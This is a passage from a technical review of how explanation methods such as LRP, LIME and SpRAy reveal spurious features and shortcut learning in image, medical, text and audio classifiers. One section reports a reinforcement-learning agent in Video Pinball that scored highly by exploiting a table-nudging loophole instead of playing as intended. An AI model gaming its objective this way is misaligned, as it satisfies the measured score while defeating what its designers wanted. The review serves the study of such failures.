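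Both localisation measures improved. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one worsened and one did not change. Insertion and deletion scores varied between the five groups of patients used for testing, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07, so neither score's change is clearly larger than chance. Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one architecture, one explanation method and one random seed, and they do not claim that consistency training generally leaves faithfulness unchanged. But their results show that overlap can clearly improve without a matching improvement in faithfulness.

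For tumours of the pituitary gland, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but the most relevant pixel was inside the tumour in less than 13% of scans. The heatmaps may have correctly shown what the networks used, even though a doctor might conclude that they were poor. Earlier research on this dataset had shown that the parts of a scan outside the tumour are enough to predict its type, partly because of how people selected the slices. If the networks used that information, a heatmap confined to the tumour would have hidden the shortcut.

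## Searching a whole dataset for spurious features

Even a reliable explanation method explains only one prediction at a time. PASCAL VOC 2007, the image collection in which horse photographs carry source tags, contains 9,963 images. Looking at one heatmap per image for ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, and every image has a separate heatmap for each of the 20 classes.

A small random sample of heatmaps will usually catch a common feature but can easily miss a rare one. About one fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, so ten random horse heatmaps have an 89% chance of including a tagged photograph. If only 1% had a tag, the chance would be 10%. Looking at the photographs themselves is no more reliable. Nobody reported the tags for almost a decade, and Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that people who checked the images concentrated on the objects they expected to see.

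Summary figures are quicker to read, but they can hide spurious features. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the box around an object by the average inside it. A high ratio shows that a model uses the background, but not which part of it. An average over a class can also hide a small group of images that the model treats differently.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

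Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. It has six steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, always explaining the score of that class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Sizes from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
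3. Connect each heatmap to the *k* heatmaps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps.
4. Write the connections as a matrix and compute its eigenvalues, as explained below.
5. Sort the eigenvalues by size and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups, and a standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to one.
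6. Look at some heatmaps and photographs from each group, and judge whether the model has a good reason for its predictions.

In step 4, the matrix W has an entry wᵢⱼ of 1 if heatmaps i and j are connected and 0 if they are not. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of connections. The difference between them is called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some vector v, not entirely 0, satisfies Lv = λv. The vector assigns a number vᵢ to each heatmap, and for any such vector:

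vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of heatmaps. It is 0 if every two connected heatmaps have the same number. Groups with no connections between them can have different numbers, so L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each separate group.

Suppose two heatmaps highlight a horse and two highlight a source tag. If each heatmap is connected only to the other one that highlights the same thing, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak connection of weight 0.1 joins one horse heatmap to one tag heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, which still leaves a clear jump after the second. If that connection is as strong as the others, they are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and the jump no longer stands out.

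Lapuschkin and colleagues normalised L so that classes with different numbers of images could be compared. They could then rank all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue and start with the lowest, where separate groups were most likely. SpRAy doesn't determine whether a group is a problem, and a spurious feature that affects very few images may not form its own group.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

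Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two image classifiers. One was a deep neural network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the VOC classes. The other was an older type of model that summarises descriptions of small image patches in a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and passes it to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is highest when a model ranks all the horse photographs above the others.

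LRP assigned the network's relevance to the horse and rider, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance to the source tag in the lower left corner of the image. Bach and colleagues had already discovered this from individual heatmaps, so finding the most famous example of a spurious feature did not require SpRAy.

Editing the images confirmed the finding. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's score hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". Across the test set, this classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than the edits, because the tagged photographs all came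 from one website and may have been easier to classify for other reasons.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. One showed horses and riders, and another showed hurdles and other equestrian surroundings. The remaining two showed the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. The network's heatmaps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves. Clustering the photographs would therefore not have revealed the tag, which covers only a few pixels.

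The design of the Fisher vector classifier probably encouraged it to use the tag. The classifier computes separate numbers for different areas of the image, so it can easily learn that something in one corner predicts the class. The VOC collection is also fairly small, whereas the network had already learnt to recognise similar animals, such as zebras, from the much larger ImageNet collection.

The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water below them, and boats that hid the water received negative relevance. For a picture of a shipwreck on land, the evidence in this classifier counted strongly against "boat" and it predicted "aeroplane", while in the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". As with waterbirds, the correlation between boats and water exists in the world as well as in the dataset.

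The network also had a fault, which people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. It accepted only square images, so the software filled the space above and below a wide photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane heatmaps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders. Bach and colleagues' ratio would not have revealed this, because on average the network relied little on the background to recognise aeroplanes.

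Lapuschkin and colleagues then filled the borders in other ways:

- Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most.
- Mirroring the photograph or cropping it to a square also lowered the score.
- A random plain colour lowered it less than noise did.
- Sky blue lowered it only slightly on average, and raised it in two example photographs.

Plain borders of a suitable colour also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes. This is better evidence that the network associated plain borders with aeroplanes than the effect of noise, which might lower the score of any class simply because such images are unusual. These experiments are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which came from the alpha-beta rule in every layer, because Sixt and colleagues later found that this rule's heatmaps can be almost independent of a deep network's last layers.

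### A pinball player and a newsgroup classifier

Heatmaps can also reveal unexpected strategies other than relying on spurious features. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that had learnt to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. It scored far more than people do in Video Pinball, but its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the levers players normally use to hit the ball.

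The network controlled the ball by nudging the table. It first moved the ball through a switch at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. It then took the ball to a switch on the left, where it could score repeatedly. The game ends the turn if the player nudges too much, but the network had learnt to stay just below the limit. A real pinball machine would probably have stopped it after a few strong pushes.

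SpRAy sorted the heatmaps from about 95 seconds of play into three main groups, which corresponded to phases of this strategy. Nudging really did raise the score, so the network had found a loophole in the game rather than relying on a false cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the heatmaps made the strategy obvious from a single game, although a log of the network's button presses would probably also have shown that it ignored the flippers.

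The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME is a clearer case of a spurious correlation. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on held-out posts to 57.3% on new web pages about Christianity and atheism, where guessing would give about 50%. The classifier had relied on words in the newsgroup headers, which the web pages didn't have. It was trained in the ordinary way on a standard dataset, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built the flaw into the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

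### Medical images

Researchers got the first sign of the source tags, the aeroplane borders and the newsgroup headers from an explanation. But in the best-known medical cases, they first noticed a problem by testing a model on data from other hospitals.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images could therefore improve its predictions by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

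The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone. Knowing a patient's hospital makes it much easier to separate sick patients from healthy ones in the combined set, but doesn't help within a single hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

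Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When it was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was present in 9.9% of Mount Sinai's images and 0.1% of NIH's, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

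A separate network could identify the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps for that network highlighted a metal marker that technicians place near the patient to show left and right. These heatmaps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but not how the pneumonia network made its predictions. Covering the marker would probably not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

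Several of the same researchers found a related problem in predicting hip fractures. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reported that a network used facts about the patients and their care, as well as the fracture itself, to make its predictions.

Explanations contributed more to a study of COVID-19 detection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a common way of training networks to detect the disease in X-rays. The images of infected patients came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them copied from scientific articles, and those of other patients came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

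The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Using simpler models or a stricter definition of a positive case did not help, so DeGrave and colleagues concluded that spurious correlations were the best explanation. To identify them, they used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares an image with many reference images instead of one. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

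They also trained networks to turn an X-ray from one class into a convincing X-ray from the other. These networks altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the image edges. These changes showed how the two collections differed. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions for the altered images, so they must have used at least some of those differences.

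The most direct evidence came from swapping the markers between two X-rays. This lowered the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the infected patient, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised them by 13.85 for the other patient, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds considerably. These results come from a few selected images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to these features, but not how often the features decided a diagnosis.

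Testing a network at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, equally well at new hospitals. If more men than women were infected at both hospitals, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 and still perform well at the second.

Wallis and Buvat (2022) reported Clever Hans behaviour in a widely used collection of brain tumour scans. A tumour's type can be predicted from the rest of the scan alone, so the data contain a shortcut. Finding out whether a particular network uses it requires testing that network.

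### Models trained without labels

The classifiers discussed so far all learnt from labelled examples. Developers often build other systems on top of unsupervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, so a fault in one model can spread to many applications. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined such models with explanation methods based on LRP and found that Clever Hans behaviour was widespread.

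*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported the behaviour in one type of unsupervised model, although the later paper describes its own finding as the first of its kind. Anomaly detectors learn what normal data look like and flag anything unusual, such as a damaged product. The researchers compared each model's heatmaps with markings of the actual anomaly. Every model they studied was sometimes right for the wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed between models. Combining several models reduced the problem, probably because they had different faults.

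The comparison with markings is a localisation test, so some of the mismatches could be errors in the explanations. But the comparison is more informative for anomaly detectors than for most classifiers, because nothing outside a scratch should make an otherwise normal product look scratched.

### Naming the regions

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance is, regardless of what the image shows there. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark whose position varies would probably produce several groups instead of one. The two groups of source tags are a mild example.

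Their alternative, segment attribution tables, uses a second model to find named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The software averages the relevance within each part, then averages the results either over only the images that contain the part or over all images, counting a missing part as 0. For example, a watermark might have an average relevance of 0.5 but appear in only 20 of 100 images, while the eyes have 0.2 in all of them. The watermark scores 0.5 with the first method, which ranks it above the eyes, but only 0.1 with the second, which ranks it below them. The first method is therefore better for finding rare features, and the second for describing typical predictions.

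Hinns and Martens tested the tables by adding watermarks to random corners of zebra photographs and training networks to tell zebras from horses. When at least 15% of the zebra photographs had a watermark, the tables clearly showed the watermark's influence. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share exceeded 25%. At that point, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the difference was 50 points, because the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

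The tables gave an earlier warning than accuracy did, but the researchers knew what to look for. They had included "watermark" in the list of 12 parts for the second model to find, and without that entry the table would have had no row for it.

They also studied photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. In the training images, each activity had a typical background, such as a rock wall for climbing. They trained one network on only these images and another on a more varied set, which included some test images showing the activities against other backgrounds. The person had more relevance in the second network, but was the most important part in only one of the six tables. Developers often have no images with other backgrounds, so they could not always make this comparison.

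### Comparing networks

Some spurious features have no name because people cannot see them. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although doctors generally can't. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, address this with a method called OSCAR, which compares the heatmaps of three networks:

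- The test network is the one under suspicion.
- The attribute network predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex.
- The baseline network does the same task as the test network, but its training data are balanced so that the attribute does not predict the label.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by relevance, and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. This gives one ranking per network. If the test network uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's more than the task alone would explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation. If r_TA, r_TB and r_AB are the correlations between the test, attribute and baseline rankings, the partial correlation is:

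r = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give a result of about 0.72, so most of the resemblance between the test and attribute networks would remain after accounting for the baseline.

Achara and colleagues created shortcuts by skewing the training data. For a network that recognised blond hair, they used 4,975 each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 25 each of blond men and non-blond women. They skewed chest X-rays and brain scans by sex in a similar way. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they made the training data more balanced, the correlations fell to about 0 for X-rays and below 0 for faces.

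They also tried to predict the attribute from the networks' internal values. In one type of network trained on faces, this worked almost as well for the baseline (AUC 0.972) as for the most skewed network (0.982), although the baseline was much more accurate for the least favoured group. A network can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it, so finding that information is not evidence of a shortcut.

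To check that OSCAR had found the right regions, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of those regions while the network was running. In one face network, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while reducing random regions had little effect on average. For X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another. They suggest that the method worked less well on X-rays because signs of disease have no fixed location in the image.

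OSCAR requires users to name the attribute they suspect and have labels for it, so it can test a suspected feature but not discover an unexpected one. It also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. The source tag would fit this assumption better than the horse, which can be anywhere in the photograph.

### Describing explanations in words

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, let language models look for the patterns, so users do not have to name a suspect in advance. Their method works on sound recordings:

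1. Divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence random combinations of them and record how the classifier's output changes. A surrogate model then estimates how important each piece is, much as in LIME.
2. Keep the most important 10% of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, have a text model extract five recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings per class.
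5. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six audio-language models support.

To test it, they trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They then compared each classifier's performance on target recordings with and without the other sound. They measured performance as the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for all other classes.

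| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

Four of the five classifiers had learnt a shortcut, and the method clearly identified three of these shortcuts. For the birds, it found only a "continuous sound", which a user would have to identify by listening to the recordings. The dog classifier had not learnt to rely on the clock, and the method correctly left clocks out of its concepts. None of the accompanying sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained without them.

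Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only the sounds they had planted. The method also listed "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs, because the audio-language models had misidentified sounds in the recordings. It listed "beep" for applause too, probably because abruptly cut-off music sounded like a beep. A user who did not know which shortcuts to expect would have to investigate these concepts as well.

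## Whether explanations reveal a spurious feature nobody suspects

The best-known evidence that explanations help people notice a spurious feature is an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. The developers of LIME trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features computed by one of Google's image networks. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

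Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. The classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

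| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the task was much easier than a real search. The researchers deliberately gave the classifier one big, visible fault. The two mistakes nearly revealed it, and 12 students named snow before they had seen any explanation. A developer whose test set contains the same spurious correlation as the training set may see no such mistakes. No group answered twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds just because they looked at the photographs again. Nobody judged a sound classifier, so we don't know how often the students would have rejected one.

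The same researchers also asked people without training in machine learning to choose between two newsgroup classifiers. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The researchers had removed many such words from the other's training data, which lowered its accuracy on held-out posts from 94.0% to 88.6% but raised its accuracy on new web pages from 57.3% to 69.0%. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy alone would have picked the worse classifier. Participants who compared six explanations from each, with six words per explanation, usually chose the better one. However, someone checking a single model has no cleaner one to compare it with.

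### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues based their 2022 experiments on a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They gave the training images of one class a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

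A network trained on such images might still ignore the planted feature, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the feature and that the network did not assign to the class *c* in which they had planted it. They then added the feature and counted how often the network changed its answer to *c*:

spurious score = P(prediction with the feature added is *c* | prediction without it is not *c*)

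A network counted as spurious if its spurious score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class. The object-and-tag model has a spurious score of 1, because the only photograph it classifies as "car" is the empty one, and adding a tag changes that classification to "horse". The object-only model has a score of 0.

The score measures only reliance strong enough to change the predicted class. Suppose the first hidden unit of the object-and-tag model were ReLU(o + 2t). The tag alone would then give a horse score of 2, below the car score of 2.5, so the spurious score would be 0. Yet the tag would still raise the score of a horse photograph from 3 to 4. The experiments also leave out networks that score between 0.1 and 0.85, a range that may well include many real networks.

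To compare heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, the measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. They defined three measures:

- The known-feature measure compares the spurious network's heatmap for an image containing the feature with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the feature. A high value is good.
- The unknown-feature measure compares the spurious and normal networks' heatmaps for images without the feature. Adebayo and colleagues take a high value to mean that nothing in the heatmaps would alert a user.
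- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for images with the feature. A high value suggests that the normal network's heatmap would also look suspicious. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal one.

The results for hand X-rays were:

| Feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known feature | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
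| Tag, unknown feature | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known feature | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown feature | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

As a rough guide, Adebayo and colleagues call an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and more than 0.75 high. By that standard, the heatmaps showed the tag moderately well but hardly showed the blur. An appendix table gives much higher values for the blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, apparently from a different calculation, so it is uncertain how badly the heatmaps failed to show it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm that a model relies on a visible feature if the user already suspects it, has images that contain it, and explains the score of the right class.

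The false alarms are a more serious problem than they appear in the table. A user needs the heatmap to look different when the network really relies on the tag. For hand X-rays, the spurious networks' heatmaps were 0.09 to 0.21 closer to the ideal than the normal networks' heatmaps. For dogs, the difference almost disappeared. With plain gradients, the normal networks' heatmaps were slightly closer to the ideal (0.76 against 0.71), although those networks did not rely on the tag. The tag's sharp edges may have been enough to make it appear in the heatmaps.

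Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user illustrates with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied these as concepts, but not the blur. The scores for other concepts did not indicate a problem. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by dividing images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined, much as LIME can miss a small feature when its superpixels are poor.

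### The missing baseline

The values for unknown features are hard to interpret. With three of the four methods, the spurious and normal networks' heatmaps for untagged hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own guide, so the heatmaps did differ. But two normal networks also produce different heatmaps if their training starts from different random weights. A similarity of 0.37 would be a strong sign of a problem if two normal networks typically had a similarity of 0.9, but no sign of one if they typically had 0.37 too.

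In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used artificial heatmaps to demonstrate another weakness of the unknown-feature measure. They made one set of ideal heatmaps and one of pure noise. For a network that relied on a planted stripe, the ideal heatmaps highlighted the stripe wherever it appeared, and its usual place in images of the stripe's class that lacked it. All the other ideal heatmaps highlighted the object. The measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it could not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. The guide to interpreting SSIM also does not carry over between experiments, since Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity of less than 0.001 between images of random noise. The two groups probably scaled their images differently.

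Cardozo and colleagues' alternative is to train a second classifier to do the user's job. It receives an explanation and predicts whether the network behind it is spurious or normal. If this classifier is as good as it can be, its average loss, measured in bits, is:

loss = 1 − D_JS

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious networks and those of normal ones. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues used the classifiers' accuracy as the score instead. Guessing gives 50% accuracy for every type of explanation.

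For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the second classifier and tested it on the other 30 of each kind. Because the training set includes many normal networks, the classifier has to learn which differences go beyond the usual variation between them. For heatmaps from integrated gradients, its accuracy was:

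| Planted feature | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The "unrelated" images did not contain the planted feature and belonged to classes in which it had never been planted. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps, but the classifier was almost always right for 3D shapes. Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a spurious feature even when the image does not contain that feature.

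A developer could not easily use that information. The classifier had learnt from 140 networks already labelled as spurious or normal, and it was tested on the same planted feature. It may also have detected a general side effect of training on altered images, such as coarser heatmaps, which would not reveal what the spurious feature was.

### LRP and LIME on planted backgrounds

The 2022 experiments on heatmaps used four gradient-based methods, but not LRP or LIME. Adebayo and colleagues say they chose the methods that had ranked highest in their earlier paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). That paper included LIME and two versions of LRP.

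Researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly without an animal present, so it had learnt to use them. For 190 images, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted all of the background and none of the animal. They also made a second ideal by weighting the first with the same method's heatmap for the background alone.

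| Method | SSIM with ideal | SSIM with adjusted ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| LRP, mixed rules | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Both versions of LRP beat gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation on both measures, so these results are not a good reason to leave LRP out of the later experiments. LIME had the best adjusted score in this table but one of the lowest unadjusted scores.

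The scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. An edge detector would highlight the same leaves and clouds with or without an animal in front of them, so it could do well on the adjusted measure without using the network. A comparison with a network that ignored the backgrounds would have shown how much of each score was due to the spurious correlation. That comparison is especially important for the mixed version of LRP, because its heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's upper layers. A background also fills most of the image, so LRP and LIME might do much worse if the spurious feature were a small tag.

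*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a similar planted correlation to compare ordinary integrated gradients with a smoothed version. The smoothed version did better both on general faithfulness tests and at showing the planted feature. This is some reason to test a method's faithfulness before using it to search for spurious features, although the two results could agree on one model by coincidence.

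### What users made of the heatmaps

A heatmap that highlights a spurious feature is useful only if somebody draws the right conclusion from it. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

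The median rating with gradients or SmoothGrad was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants who judged the spurious classifier said that the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, a clue that is missing when a classifier gets the right answer from the background.

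The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious features and did not warn the other. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The median recommendations were:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
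|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for participants without a warning, because none led them to reject the spurious classifier conclusively. The median rating for that classifier was indeed 3, the middle of the scale, with each of the three explanations. But it was 4 without an explanation, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for the normal classifier stayed at 4, so participants distinguished the two classifiers to some extent. The influential training images lowered both medians to 3, which suggests that they made participants more sceptical in general.

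Among participants who were warned, only the TCAV users gave the spurious classifier a median rating below 3. TCAV names the concepts it tests, whereas the SmoothGrad users had to interpret a heatmap themselves. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and participants who got a warning but no explanation preferred the spurious classifier to the normal one for no obvious reason.

Neither study gave participants LRP or LIME explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output for new images.

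### Planted words

Text is easier to check because a planted word is either near the top of the list or not. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented words to film reviews and online comments. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if a second word is also present.
- Two words determine the label by the order in which they occur.

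The combinations imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the number 3 alone would mean little. Bastings and colleagues tested two types of network, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older type that reads text in sequence). After training on the altered data, the networks correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing a planted shortcut. Networks trained on the original data correctly classified 50% of the same texts, so the higher accuracy must have come from the planted words.

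The researchers then counted how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top, taking one word for a single-word shortcut and two for the others. For long film reviews, the shares were:

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, with second word | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, with second word | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
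| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

LIME almost always found planted shortcuts that were single words, but often missed one of the words when the shortcut was a combination of two. Gradient length was the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM. So a method that finds one planted shortcut may miss a slightly more complicated one, or the same one in another type of network.

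The way a word's gradient is reduced to a single score also mattered. The gradient is a vector with one entry for each number that represents the word. Using the vector's length as the score gave the good results for BERT. Averaging the entries instead lowered the share of planted words found to between 34% and 46%, because positive and negative values cancel. Bastings and colleagues say this explains why another group, which used averages, had found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time.

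The share of planted words that LIME found depended on the number of altered copies and on what replaced the removed words. When explaining BERT on long reviews with order shortcuts, LIME found 44% of the planted words with 100 copies, 70% with 1,000 and 71% with 3,000. On short reviews with a two-word combination, it found 88% when BERT's "unknown word" token replaced the removed words and 62% when the "mask" token did. The researchers suspect that BERT handles the mask token less well because the token does not occur when BERT is trained to classify reviews.

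The study did not include LRP, and the poor results of gradient times input on BERT do not show how well LRP's rules for transformers would have performed.

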